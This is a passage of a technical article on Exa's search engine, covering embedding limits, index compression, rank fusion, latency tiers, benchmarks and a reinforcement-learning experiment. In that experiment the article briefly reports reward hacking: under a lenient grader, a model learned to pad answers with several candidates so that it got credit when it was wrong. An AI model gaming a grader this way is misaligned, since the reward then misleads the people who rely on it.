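A deeper objection to relying on embeddings appeared in August 2025, after Exa had already made this choice. The paper by Weller and colleagues argued that a single embedding can't represent every combination of relevant documents. Its "who likes X?" test, called LIMIT, is hard because of how the answers overlap. The researchers took 46 people, who form 1,035 pairs, and made almost every pair the right answer to some question. The other 49,954 people in the collection are never right. A smaller version leaves them out, so that a system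 only has to pick two documents out of 46. These are the shares of right documents in the first two results:

| System | Small version of LIMIT |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading all 46 documents | 100% |
| BM25 | 98% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, one embedding per token | 84% |
| Promptriever, 4,096 numbers | 54% |
| Promptriever, first 256 numbers | 19% |
| Gemini Embedding, 3,072 numbers | 34% |
| Gemini Embedding, first 256 numbers | 15% |

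Google trained its Gemini embeddings with Matryoshka, as Exa did its own, and cutting them to 256 numbers still more than halved the score. Exa's database makes the same cut for its first search. (Reranking with full embeddings can restore only what those embeddings contain.)

The paper blamed the number of dimensions. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, replied that five numbers are enough for LIMIT, and that 2*k* + 1 numbers are enough for any set of *k* documents, however large the collection. There is a neat way to see why. Number the documents *t* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give each one the embedding (1, *t*, *t*², *t*³, *t*⁴). To retrieve documents 2 and 4, use the query embedding (−64, 96, −52, 12, −1). The dot product then works out as:

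$$-(t-2)^2(t-4)^2$$

This is zero for documents 2 and 4 and negative for all others. The first six documents score −9, 0, −1, 0, −9 and −64. The same formula works for any other pair, with that pair's numbers in the brackets.

But a search engine can't use these embeddings. The one for document 50,000 contains the number 6.25 × 10¹⁸, and once the engine scales all embeddings to the same length, the differences between scores almost vanish. For embeddings of this size, *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) can guarantee a gap of only about 10⁻²⁰ between the scores of right and wrong documents in a collection as large as LIMIT. Exa stores each number in an embedding as one bit, which is too imprecise to preserve a gap that small.

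The useful question is therefore how many dimensions it takes to keep a reasonable gap. The original paper's figures, 809 dimensions for sets of 100 pages and 7,137 for sets of 1,000, assumed a gap of 0.2. *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a large collection the gap can't exceed 1/√*k* if every set of *k* documents must be retrievable. That limit is 0.1 for sets of 100 pages and lower for sets of 1,000, so no number of dimensions can give a gap of 0.2 in either case.

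The objection still holds with a smaller gap. For a gap of 0.05 and sets of 100 out of ten billion pages, the original formula gives a minimum of 523 dimensions, which is fewer than Exa's full embeddings have but twice as many as its first search uses. The growth of the web matters much less. Bangachev and colleagues proved that the dimensions needed for the largest possible gap grow in proportion to *k* log(*n*/*k*), so for sets of ten, going from a million pages to a billion raises the requirement by only about 60%.

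Recent experiments suggest that what a model learns is a bigger problem than what embeddings could represent. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026), Wikum, Mishra and colleagues kept the document embeddings of two models fixed and used the right answers to calculate the best query embedding for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these ideal query embeddings retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. The models' own query embeddings rarely retrieved more than half, and often less than a quarter.

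Training didn't close the gap. On BRIGHT, a collection of questions that require reasoning, the larger model learned to retrieve 98% of the right documents for its training questions but only 25% for new ones. The ideal queries can overstate what a model could achieve, because they are calculated from the right answers and can exploit accidents of the embeddings that no model could learn from a question's wording. Still, they show that the documents' embeddings weren't what limited these models.

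The same researchers proved that this can happen even when a good solution exists. In the task they constructed, changing one word of a query, say from "waterproof insulated jacket" to "lightweight waterproof jacket", can change the entire set of correct documents. A small neural network could represent the perfect query embeddings. But a method that learns only from averages over the training data, as common training methods roughly do, needs an exponential number of those averages to beat chance. They concede that the task is contrived, and a method that uses the examples individually solves it quickly.

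S and colleagues trained embedding models on some of LIMIT's questions and tested them on others. The share of relevant documents found in the first ten results rose from about 1% to 40%, but recall on MS MARCO, a standard collection of web queries, fell by more than 40%. For a model with one embedding per token, the share rose from 40% to 98%, and recall on MS MARCO fell by only about 1%.

Such multi-vector models compare each token of the query with every token of the document, keep the best match score for each query token and add up the scores. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed a family of search tasks that multi-vector models can represent at a moderate size, but that single embeddings would have to be exponentially large to represent. The drawback of multi-vector models is that they store an embedding for every token. At Exa's 32 bytes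 per embedding, a page of 1,000 tokens would take up 32,000 bytes, and a billion such pages would take up 32 terabytes.

Hybrid retrieval takes less computation, and according to VentureBeat, Weller's team recommends it to developers. It nearly solves the LIMIT test, because the thing a person likes appears word for word in the right documents. It helps less when neither of the methods it combines works well, as in the synonym version of the test. In Tateno's tests, the first 100 results of a hybrid contained an average of 87% of the relevant documents, even though the collections were tiny by web standards.

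This matters for Exa when queries combine conditions, which it advertises its ability to handle. Weller and colleagues use the example "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", taken from an existing test. By joining other categories with "or", a user could ask for an enormous number of different sets of novels, and no embedding can represent them all. An AI agent can easily get around this by running one search for novels from 1849 and another for George Sand novels, then combining the results. Queries that use "and" are harder, because the few pages that meet both conditions may rank too low in both searches to be found.

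### Compressing the keyword index

A keyword index takes up much more memory than compressed embeddings. Exa's BM25 index needed over 1.8 terabytes per billion documents, or about 1,800 bytes per page, compared with 32 bytes for the one-bit embedding. The embedding is the same size for every page, whereas an inverted index has an entry for each different word on the page.

To save time, Exa's keyword search starts with the rarest words in the query and drops pages that can no longer reach the top results. In the earlier example, "shirts without stripes", the three words had weights of 4.6, 1.4 and 6.9. On a page of average length, repeating a word can multiply its weight by at most 2.2, so a page without "stripes" can score at most (4.6 + 1.4) × 2.2 = 13.2. Once the engine has enough pages above that score, it can skip every average-length page that lacks the word.

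That left the memory problem. For each word, the index stored a postings list of pairs, each with a document's number (4 bytes) and the number of times the word occurs in it (1 byte), plus some padding. Exa made these lists smaller in several steps, which are easiest to follow on a short one. Suppose a word occurs in six documents:

| Document | 7 | 12 | 15 | 90 | 140 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
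| Occurrences | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At 5 bytes per pair, this takes 30 bytes without the padding.

1. Group the documents by the number of occurrences. The word occurs once in 7, 15, 140 and 500, and twice in 12 and 90. The index now needs to store each count only once per group.
2. Add 1 to every document number, so that no number is zero. The groups become 8, 16, 141, 501 and 13, 91.
3. Replace each number after the first with its distance from the one before (delta coding). The groups become 8, 8, 125, 360 and 13, 78.
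4. Write each number in as few bytes as possible. In a common scheme, a byte holds a value from 0 to 127, plus 128 if another byte follows. Only 360 is too large for one byte. It equals 104 + 2 × 128, so it becomes 232 (104 + 128) followed by 2.
5. Join the groups with a zero between them, which can't be mistaken for data because the other bytes are never zero. In front, put two bytes whose bits mark which counts occur, here 1 and 2.

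The six entries now look like this:

**[two-byte header] 8 8 125 232 2 0 13 78**

That makes 10 bytes, a third of the original size. To read the list, the engine adds up the distances and subtracts 1, which gives 7, 15, 140 and 500 for the first group.

In the real index, delta coding and variable-length numbers cut the average size of a document number from 4 bytes to 1.3. The savings are largest for common words, whose document numbers are close together. Exa also compresses the longest lists with zstd, a general-purpose compression program. Many words occur in only one document, and for these the index stores just the document's number. All the lists are stored in one long block of memory, so the index can locate each word's list using only a position and a length, which take 8 bytes instead of the 24 bytes of bookkeeping previously needed.

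The header can store only counts from 1 to 15, and Exa says that counts much higher than that add little to search quality. The BM25 formula supports this. On a page of average length, 15 occurrences of a word multiply its weight by 2.04, and more occurrences can raise that multiplier to at most 2.2.

Together, the changes cut the index's memory by more than half, to roughly 0.9 terabytes per billion documents. Decoding takes extra work, but the average response time fell by 10%, which Exa attributes to the engine reading fewer bytes in a more predictable order. These are the company's own measurements. Exa argues in its post that search results will also improve because it can now consider more keyword candidates, but it gives no measurement of that.

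### Merging the two lists

A hybrid engine still has to turn two rankings into one. It can't simply add the scores, because a BM25 score may be 14.1 where a dot product is 0.96. A common solution is reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and uses only the ranks:

$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{\text{lists containing }d}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank of }d}$$

The constant 60 keeps the first few places from dominating. Prakash and Sridhar (2026), in *Composing a Search Engine*, an Exa post about the software that coordinates its searches, use this value in an example that merges 50 results from embeddings with 30 from keywords. Suppose the query is "how to fix Rust error E0502", and four of the pages rank as follows (the ranks are made up):

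| Page | Embedding rank | Keyword rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum thread that explains the error | 10 | 8 | 1/70 + 1/68 = 0.0290 |
| Long tutorial that mentions the code once | 2 | 30 | 1/62 + 1/90 = 0.0272 |
| General guide that never mentions the code | 1 | not in list | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| List of software changes that repeats the code | not in list | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 |

The forum thread ranks first overall even though it isn't near the top of either list. With these settings, a page that both searches find always ranks above a page that only one finds. Even a page in last place on both lists scores 1/110 + 1/90, or 0.0202.

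That is good for a query like this one, but it limits how much fusion can make up for embeddings' failures. On a LIMIT question, keyword search would typically rank the two right people first and second, and embeddings would miss them. If the lists share no pages, both people end up among the first four results. But if the lists share ten other pages, as they easily might on the open web, those ten come first, and an engine that returns only ten results drops the right answers. A reranker can prevent this if it gets the whole merged list of up to 80 pages. Exa's diagram of its search pipeline includes a reranker after the first searches.

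## July 2025 to April 2026: faster, slower and specialised search

For two years, Exa's search API let developers choose between embedding and keyword search, but not between a quick search and a thorough one. Between July 2025 and March 2026, Exa turned its engine into several services with different response times. Developers choose one by changing a single word in the request.

| Service | Launch | Response time | Price per 1,000 requests | Method |
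|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | February 2026 | under 200 ms | $7 | embedding search tuned for speed |
| Fast | July 2025 | under 425 ms; under 350 ms from October 2025 | $7 | streamlined embedding model and reranker |
| Auto (default) | December 2024, improved October 2025 | about 1 s | $7 | several search methods, then a reranker |
| Deep | October 2025, rebuilt March 2026 | 3.5 s at first; 4 to 12 s from March 2026 | $12 | a language model plans several searches and writes up the results |
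| Deep (Reasoning) | March 2026 | 12 to 50 s | $15 | Deep with more reasoning |

The times are Exa's own figures. Exa (2026) introduced these prices in March, and they include the text and highlights of ten pages per search. A thousand searches previously cost $5, according to Sacra's *Exa at $10M growing 11x YoY*, and Exa charged extra for the text. In a sample request from November 2025, the search cost half a cent and the text 1.7 cents. The new prices are therefore much lower for a program that reads the pages, but apparently higher for one that uses only the links.

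### Below half a second

Exa released Fast first, on 29 July 2025. It uses streamlined versions of Exa's embedding model and reranker, which give up a little quality for speed. In Exa's own test, which sent thousands of random queries from a data centre in northern California, Fast beat Brave and services that copy Google's results on speed by over 30%. In *The world's fastest search API*, Bryk (2025) left every other search API out of the comparison, arguing that they all wrap either Brave or one of those services and so had to be slower.

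Bryk used the result to argue that a wrapper can never be the fastest. A wrapper answers a query by loading Google's results page in a browser in a server farm, which takes a median of over 700 milliseconds. It can avoid this delay for common queries by storing their results, but not for a query nobody has sent before. Exa evidently had this in mind when it tested Instant, because it added random words to the test queries so that no provider could answer from a cache.

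Instant followed in February 2026. Bryk (2026), in *Introducing Exa Instant*, puts its response time at under 200 milliseconds, and the network accounted for roughly 50 of them in Exa's test. Exa's *Changelog* (2026) gives a figure of under 150, which fits if it leaves the network out. Exa found Instant up to 15 times as fast as its rivals, which were Tavily, Brave and Parallel. Later in 2026 Exa's documentation listed about 250 milliseconds for Instant and 450 for Fast, both slower than the launch figures. (Exa steered developers away from both in October 2026, in favour of a service called Lite.)

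Faster searches save an agent more time when it runs them one after another than when it runs them in parallel. Bryk's example is a research agent that makes 50 searches and saves 200 milliseconds on each, or ten seconds altogether. That total is right if the agent waits for each result before it sends the next query. If it sends ten queries at a time, it waits only five times and saves one second.

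Auto, the default since December 2024, changed less visibly. At first it sent each query to whichever search method seemed to suit it. In July 2025 Exa stopped returning a relevance score with Auto's results because a new design could no longer produce a meaningful one. By November 2025, according to Exa, Auto combined results from several methods and ordered them with a reranker. This may explain the loss of the score, since different methods' scores aren't comparable.

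### A month on 144 GPUs

Exa 2.0, released on 10 October 2025, brought a new embedding model. Bryk (2025), in *Introducing Exa 2.0*, says the company trained the model for over a month on its cluster of 144 Nvidia H200 GPUs using "new embedding techniques", but doesn't describe the techniques or give the model's size.

The cluster cost $5 million. It consists of 18 servers with eight GPUs each, has 20 terabytes of GPU memory and draws 100 kilowatts, according to Exa. The company's first cluster had 80 A100 GPUs, but by late 2024 Exa needed 100 times as much computation to run its models and had five times as many machine-learning engineers competing for the hardware. On paper the new cluster is nearly six times as fast as the old one, so a training run that used to take a week takes about a day.

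All 144 GPUs running for 30 days would provide 103,680 GPU-hours. This is best read as an upper limit for each month of training, because the run, which lasted longer than 30 days, probably shared the cluster with other work. While Exa was writing its description of the cluster, the machines were also embedding billions of pages and training a reranker.

It is also less expensive than it sounds. If the hardware lasts four years, each GPU-hour costs about a dollar, so a month of the whole cluster costs roughly $100,000 plus 72 megawatt-hours of electricity. Training is only part of the bill, though. Embeddings from two different models aren't comparable, so a new model normally has to process every page in the index again. Exa had tens of billions of pages by then. Suppose there were 20 billion with 1,000 tokens each, and that the model had seven billion parameters, a size that Exa uses as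 an example of what the cluster can train. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads:

$$2\times(7\times10^{9})\times(2\times10^{13})=2.8\times10^{23}$$

At its theoretical peak of 1.43 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, the cluster would need 23 days for that, and real programs seldom reach half the peak. Under these assumptions, embedding the index would take about as long as training the model. (Bryk also writes that Exa refreshes these pages every minute. Downloading 20 billion pages in a minute would mean 333 million per second, so presumably the index takes in some changes every minute.)

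In September 2025, Exa raised an $85 million Series B led by the venture firm Benchmark at a $700 million valuation, Bloomberg reported. SiliconANGLE (2025) expected Exa to use the money to make its GPU cluster five times as large.

Exa 2.1 came out 45 days after Exa 2.0. Bryk (2025), in *Introducing Exa 2.1*, says that the company had increased both its pre-training compute and its test-time compute, the computation used for each query, "by an order of magnitude". The pre-training increase is hard to reconcile with Exa's hardware if the comparison is with Exa 2.0. A cluster five times as large, running continuously between the two releases, would supply about 780,000 GPU-hours, or 7.5 times what the old cluster would supply in 30 days. Exa may have rented more GPUs, started the run earlier or used only part of its cluster for the previous model.

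Exa tested version 2.1 in two ways. In the simpler test, a program sent each question unchanged to a search API and gave ten results to GPT-5 mini, which wrote an answer. In the other test, GPT-5 wrote its own queries and could search up to ten times. GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both. Exa reported that Fast was the most accurate search API that responds in under half a second, and that Deep was the most accurate of all. Both tests score the language model's answer, which the model may know without reading any results. Exa's researchers raised this objection to such tests four months later.

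### Searching, reading and searching again

Exa's Deep service is for questions that a single search can't answer because the second thing to look up depends on what the first search finds. In the October announcement, Bryk describes Deep as searching, processing what it finds and searching again until it has the best information. The documentation that Exa (2025) published in November describes only one round of searching, in which a language model writes variations of the query and Exa searches for all of them at once, merges and ranks the results, and adds a summary of each page.

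In an example from the documentation, the query is "blog post about AI" and the variations are "AI blogpost" and "machine learning blogs". The sample response took 2.6 seconds and shows two results, neither of which is a blog post. One is the home page of a site called AI Blog, and the other is the front page of Google's AI blog. More searches can't help much if the queries all mean nearly the same thing, and Exa advises developers to have a strong language model write the variations.

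In March 2026 Exa rebuilt Deep on top of Instant. According to Exa (2026), a language model now works out the intent behind a query and starts several search agents in parallel, and Deep then combines what they find into an answer with citations. Exa's example asks for the top aerospace companies and the names of their chief executives. Exa publishes only the request and part of the answer, so the searches in the first three steps here are invented:

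1. The developer sends the question with a schema, a template that lists the fields to fill in. Here each company has a `company_name` and a `ceo_name`.
2. The language model writes several searches, such as "largest aerospace companies by revenue" and "leading aircraft and defence manufacturers", and Exa runs them at the same time.
3. The results name RTX and Boeing, among others. Deep can now search for "RTX chief executive" and "Boeing chief executive", which it couldn't have done before it knew the companies.
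4. Deep fills in the template. It pairs RTX with Christopher T. Calio and Boeing with Kelly Ortberg, and attaches sources and a confidence level to individual fields.

Deep cites an executive profile on Fintool, a financial research site, as its source for Calio's name and rates its confidence as "high". A program can check that one page without repeating the research, which is an advantage over an answer with a list of links at the end. But that source doesn't show that RTX belongs on the list. "Top" could mean revenue, market value or number of aircraft, and the template has no field for the criterion, so a developer who cares about it has to ask for it.

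Exa called this version faster and cheaper. The price did fall by 20%, but Exa's new range for response times starts at 4 seconds, while the median in October was 3.5 seconds. The new version does more work for each request, so perhaps Exa meant that it was faster for the same quality. In Exa's own tests, Deep was quicker and more accurate than Perplexity and Parallel on three sets of hard questions.

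The most expensive version, Deep Max, combines a leading language model with dozens of parallel searches. Exa's *Introducing Deep Max* (2026) reports these results from tests that Exa ran:

| Test | Deep Max | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Search QA | 90% in 64 s | You.com Frontier: 84% in 5,908 s |
| Deep Search QA | 90% in 64 s | Parallel Ultra 8x: 82% in 1,703 s |
| FRAMES | 94% in 11 s | Parallel Ultra: 88% in 1,457 s |

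On a third test, HLE-Search, Deep Max scored 80% in 25 seconds. GPT-5.4 with its own search tool was equally accurate but took about twice as long. The differences in speed are too large to be measurement error, but the differences in accuracy are harder to credit to Exa's search engine, because Exa doesn't name the language model in Deep Max or show how that model performs with another company's search. Deep Max was not yet on general sale in April 2026 because Exa was still working on its quality and cost.

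### One query in 180 milliseconds

By 2026 even an ordinary search involved many small steps, and different customers needed different steps. Exa had written its search process as a long program full of conditions. When an obvious page was missing from the results, engineers had to dig through logs to find out which step had dropped it. In April 2026 Prakash and Sridhar described the replacement, called Canon, which represents each search as a graph. Each node is a step, and arrows connect it to the steps that use its output. Canon runs independent steps at the same time and records what each step did.

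Their example trace follows a query from start to finish:

| Time after the request | Step |
|---|---|
| 0–5 ms | Enrichment adds information to the query |
| 5–80 ms | The main web index searches for pages |
| 25–80 ms | The keyword index also searches, after another step has split the query into words |
| 80 ms | The web index finishes first, and Canon cancels the keyword search, a news search and a step that looks for names |
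| 82–122 ms | The reranker reorders the pages |
| 125–153 ms | Exa extracts passages, while a safety filter runs until 143 ms |
| 155–180 ms | Exa assembles and returns the response |

Enrichment can change what the engine looks for. In the post's diagram, it adds two filters that the user did not request to the query "The best search engine", one for pages dated from 2025 to the present and another for pages that contain "search engine". The date filter is useful because an old article on the best search engine would be of little use.

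In this trace, the reranker receives results only from whichever index responds first, whereas rank fusion has to wait for both. Suppose the keyword search would have taken 110 milliseconds. Waiting for it would have delayed the response by 30 milliseconds, but not waiting loses every page that only the keyword search would have found. For a query with an error code or an unusual surname, that could be the page the user wants. Canon supports both designs, and Prakash and Sridhar don't say how often Exa uses each.

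A race saves time but wastes some computation, because the losers have already been running for up to 75 milliseconds. Canon limits the waste by cancelling any step that depended on them. It also starts a step only when a later one needs its output, and computes that output only once if two steps need it.

The post's diagram of the whole engine shows that Exa removes some results before reranking if too many come from the same website. The reranker then combines each page's relevance with a separate authority score. Exa would have less reason to score authority separately if link prediction worked as a "neural PageRank" as well as Bryk suggested.

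Canon's graphs can't contain loops. That suits an ordinary search, which runs from query to response, but not Deep, which may need to search again after reading its first results. Deep therefore probably calls the whole pipeline repeatedly from outside, which fits Bryk's description of it as built on top of the faster services.

### Passages instead of pages

Highlights are the passages that Exa extracts near the end of the trace. *Scaling our highlights server* (Yuan, 2024) describes the original version, which dates from February 2024. Exa split the full text of each result into chunks, computed an embedding for every chunk while the user waited, and returned the chunks that best matched the query. This is embedding search over one page instead of the whole web. It avoids a weakness of using a single embedding per page, which has to represent everything on the page, but Exa can't compute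 the matches in advance because they depend on the query.

Exa later trained a new model for the task and published results in April 2026. Exa (2026) says that extraction takes under 100 milliseconds and runs again for each request. In the company's own test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a language model answered as accurately from 500 characters of highlights as from the first 8,000 characters of the page. At four characters per token, highlights from ten results would take up about 1,250 tokens instead of 20,000.

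The comparison is less impressive than the 16-to-1 ratio implies, because the first 8,000 characters are easy to beat. They include the introduction even when the answer is elsewhere. On long technical documents, where the answer may be tens of thousands of tokens down, 500 characters of highlights scored 60% and the baseline 6%. Almost any method that uses the query would beat the opening 80 words of a manual. A more useful test would compare highlights with a simple alternative, such as splitting the page into passages and ranking them with BM25. Exa's finding that 4,000 characters of highlights beat 32,000 characters of full text is better evidence, because many whole pages fit within 32,000 characters.

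SimpleQA questions also need only single facts as answers. A question such as "why did the company change its accounting method?" may need an explanation several paragraphs long, and an excerpt can omit the sentence that qualifies it. Exa's documentation recommends 4,000 characters for general use, eight times as many as in the headline result.

### People and companies

Finding law startups whose founders know Rust, Bryk's example, requires facts from several pages. For people and companies, Exa collects such facts in advance. It gives each person or company an entry with structured attributes, such as location, employer or founding year, and combines search by meaning with filters on those attributes. For a query about Japanese AI companies founded in 2023, it can filter by country and founding year and use the embedding only to match the subject. Criteria that Exa has not extracted as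 attributes still depend on the embedding and the keywords.

Exa launched people search in December 2025 with an index of more than a billion people and an embedding model fine-tuned for the purpose. Exa (2025) built the system to handle over 50 million updates per week, and according to the documentation for Exa's *People Search*, the index is refreshed weekly. At 50 million a week, updating a billion profiles would take 20 weeks, so a weekly refresh can keep the whole index current only if most profiles need no update. Company search followed in January 2026 and covers more than 50 million companies.

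Exa published a benchmark with each. To design the one for people, it grouped 10,000 past queries from its users and wrote 1,400 new ones of two kinds. The first kind is for finding one person, such as the vice-president of operations at a certain manufacturer. For these, Exa chose people who have public profiles but aren't famous enough for a language model to identify without searching. The second kind describes a type of person, such as "mid-level onboarding specialists based in San Diego". A language model checks each result against the description, and the score is the percentage of results that fit.

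The company benchmark has 605 queries that look for companies and 201 that ask for a fact about one, and avoids well-known names for the same reason. Exa ran both benchmarks and reported these results:

| Measure | Exa | Brave | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: right person in first place | 72.0% | 44.4% | 20.8% |
| People: right person in the first ten | 94.5% | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| People: results that fit the description | 63.3% | 30.2% | 26.9% |
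| Companies: recall in the first ten | 94.2% | 72.9% | 78.6% |
| Companies: precision | 65.9% | 39.2% | 40.4% |
| Companies: facts correct | 79% | 65% | 66% |

Exa's lead over Parallel in finding the right person shrinks from 51 points to 20 when the first ten results are counted instead of only the first. The difference would therefore matter much less for a program that reads all ten than for a person who clicks on the top link. The precision figures matter more for an agent that compiles a list. It would have to discard more than a third of Exa's results and about 70% of Brave's.

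These results are good evidence that a specialised index beats general web search at this task, but weaker evidence that Exa's models are better. Exa trained its people search on the kinds of query its users send, then built the test from the same kinds. One of its examples of a real company query is "Wi-Fi companies that are not Verizon". Embedding models handle this "X but not Y" form badly. None of the benchmark's five categories is specifically for exclusions, so the scores don't show whether the structured attributes help with them.

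The database supplier Zilliz says its product cut Exa's search time from seconds to under 200 milliseconds, but the product can't have sped up ordinary web searches, which don't run on Zilliz.

### Code

Coding assistants need search because software libraries change after a language model's training ends. *exa-code* (Zeller, 2025) gives an example with Prefect, a library for automating tasks. A model had to mark a function as one that updates a certain file. The correct code, `@materialize(output_asset_uri)`, passes the file's address directly, but the model wrote `@materialize(asset_uris=[output_asset_uri])`, which uses a parameter that doesn't exist. A model would invent this name because it is plausible, and a programmer might not notice the error for the same reason.

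Exa released exa-code in September 2025 to prevent such errors. It runs a hybrid search over more than a billion pages, extracts code examples from the best ones and reranks the examples. If the examples answer the query, it returns only them, usually a few hundred tokens. Otherwise it returns the full documentation page, since some libraries explain their functions in prose. In Exa's own test, exa-code prevented more invented functions and parameters than the other tools and used the fewest tokens.

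A larger benchmark, WebCode, followed in March 2026. Its most useful idea is to score correctness and groundedness separately. Correctness measures whether a language model's final answer is right, and groundedness measures whether the text returned by the search contains the answer. *WebCode* (Ahn, Cammany and Sridhar, 2026) gives an example involving a page of Apple's documentation. Claude's tool for fetching pages returned only a notice that the page required JavaScript, but the model still answered correctly because the documentation was in its training data. A correctness score alone would have given the tool full marks even though it failed to retrieve the documentation.

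By the same argument, correctness scores on public question sets, including SimpleQA and the tests for Exa 2.1, partly measure the language model's memory. If a model can answer a question without search results, it will do equally well with 500 characters of highlights and with 8,000 characters of text.

Exa designed and ran all four parts of WebCode. The first part measures how faithfully a tool extracts the text of 250 web pages. To get a reference version, Exa opened each page in a browser, took screenshots and had a language model turn them into text without menus or sidebars. Exa scored 82.8 out of 100 for completeness, against 74.2 for Parallel and 59.8 for Claude's tool, which returned nothing for 12% of the pages.

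In the second part, the tool gets a page and a question and has to find the relevant passage. Exa's highlights contained the answer 94.8% of the time, Parallel's excerpts 85.6% and Claude's 81.5%. Claude's final answers were right more often than that, 85.9% of the time, perhaps because the model sometimes answered from memory. The comparison isn't at equal length, because Claude's excerpts were 319 tokens long and Exa's were 696.

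In the third part, the tool has to find facts buried deep in long technical documents, this time by searching the whole web. Exa kept only questions that two leading language models each failed to answer from memory in three attempts.

| Search engine | Results contain the answer | Average tokens | Share of results with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | 79.4% | 688 | 26% |
| Brave | 76.3% | 1,229 | 33% |
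| Parallel | 75.3% | 622 | 17% |
| Perplexity | 64.6% | 754 | 22% |
| Tavily | 61.1% | 464 | 16% |

The published results cover 307 questions, so Exa's lead over Brave is about ten questions. If the two engines' errors were independent, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Exa's advantage here is that it used a little over half as many tokens as Brave, though a larger share of Brave's results contained the answer.

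The way Exa chose the questions also favours Exa. It took each question from a known page, then verified the answer with research agents that searched through Exa Deep. Questions on topics that Exa's index covers badly were less likely to pass this check, and no similar check removed questions that were hard for Brave or Parallel.

The last part tests whether agents can write working code, which is what customers want. Its 33 tasks cover nine programming languages, and each depends on a library change introduced after 1 August 2025. Exa dropped a task if a leading model already knew about the change, and made the task harder if a model could solve it without searching. A task counts as solved only when the agent's program passes automatic tests, so a fluent explanation or a lenient grader can't affect the result. But Exa again used Deep to find the changes behind the tasks, so other engines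 had to look for facts that Exa had already shown it could find.

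## May 2026: an experiment in training a model to search with Exa or with Google results

Exa's earlier benchmarks tested search engines with language models that were already trained. On 13 May 2026 the company published an experiment with models still learning to search. In *How Search Quality Shapes RL Outcomes*, Kim and Sridhar (2026) trained two copies of a small open model to answer multi-step questions. One copy searched with Exa and the other with a SERP service that stood in for Google. The Exa copy scored higher on all six benchmarks and reached the SERP copy's final level with less than a third of the tokens.

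Kim and Sridhar's figures suggest that Exa's results were somewhat more useful for these questions, and that a model benefited from them when it answered, whichever engine it had trained with. This explanation is simpler and fits the figures better than their conclusion that the choice of search engine improves what a model learns.

### How the model learned to search

Both copies started as Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. It could already call a search tool, but it usually searched only once per question. Kim and Sridhar trained both copies by reinforcement learning, without showing them examples of good searches. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely.

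The questions came from two public collections, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and most need facts from several pages. The model made 16 attempts at each question, with up to ten messages per attempt. Each search returned five web pages, cut to at most 2,000 characters each because longer texts quickly filled the model's limit of 32,000 tokens. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored 0, and an attempt that ran over the token limit scored −0.25.

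The training method, Dr. GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same question. An attempt's advantage *A* is its reward *R* minus the group's average:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}R_j$$

Suppose four attempts are right, eleven are wrong and one is too long. The average is (4 − 0.25) / 16, or 0.23, so the right attempts get an advantage of +0.77, the wrong ones −0.23 and the overlong one −0.48. Training then raises or lowers the probability of the tokens the model wrote in each attempt, in proportion to that attempt's advantage. A pointless search in a successful attempt gets credit too, but over many attempts such searches will appear in failures as well.

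Dr. GRPO corrects an older method, GRPO, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and each attempt's update by the attempt's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed both divisions. Dividing by length makes the penalty per token smaller for a long wrong answer than for a short one, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Kim and Sridhar compare how many tokens the copies use, and GRPO alone could have lengthened the less successful copy's attempts.

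They trained only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves each of the model's weight matrices *W* as it is and adds a small correction:

$$W'=W+\gamma BA$$

Here *γ* is a constant. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million numbers. At rank 32, which Kim and Sridhar used, *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, so together they contain 256,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. That is probably enough for this kind of training. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, whose service Exa used for the training, reports that adapters match full training in reinforcement learning on maths problems, even at rank 1. Each attempt provides only about one bit of information (whether it succeeded), and each of Exa's runs had about 100,000 attempts, over 100 steps of 64 questions.

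The initial grader accepted any reply that contained the expected answer, so the model learned to write long replies that mentioned several candidates. When asked for a medieval baron's maternal grandfather, the model named the wrong man but got full marks because its explanation also mentioned the right one, Roger Mortimer. Kim and Sridhar switched to the grader from SimpleQA, a language model that judges whether the answer itself is correct.

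### Exa's lead before and after training

To test the models, Kim and Sridhar used 200 questions from each of six benchmarks and had the model attempt every question 200 times. They report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If *c* of *n* attempts at a question were right, the estimate is:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 20 right answers in 200 attempts, pass@1 is 10% and pass@5 is 41%. Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable on questions it could already sometimes answer without helping it solve new ones, which raises pass@1 but not pass@50. Testing larger values of *k* is a check for this. Both copies improved at every *k* up to 50, and the Exa copy scored higher at each one.

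These are the pass@1 scores in per cent, with Exa's first in each pair. The last column is for a much larger model of the same family, which Kim and Sridhar did not train.

| Benchmark | 4B untrained (Exa / SERP) | Exa's lead | 4B trained (Exa / SERP) | Exa's lead | 235B untrained (Exa / SERP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 65.1 / 57.9 | 7.2 | 76.7 / 69.2 | 7.5 | 73.0 / 68.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 50.0 / 46.1 | 3.9 | 83.9 / 79.8 | 4.1 | 77.4 / 74.7 |
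| HotpotQA | 52.1 / 49.1 | 3.0 | 69.4 / 68.4 | 1.0 | 63.2 / 62.0 |
| FRAMES | 31.6 / 27.2 | 4.4 | 56.6 / 52.1 | 4.5 | 60.4 / 57.8 |
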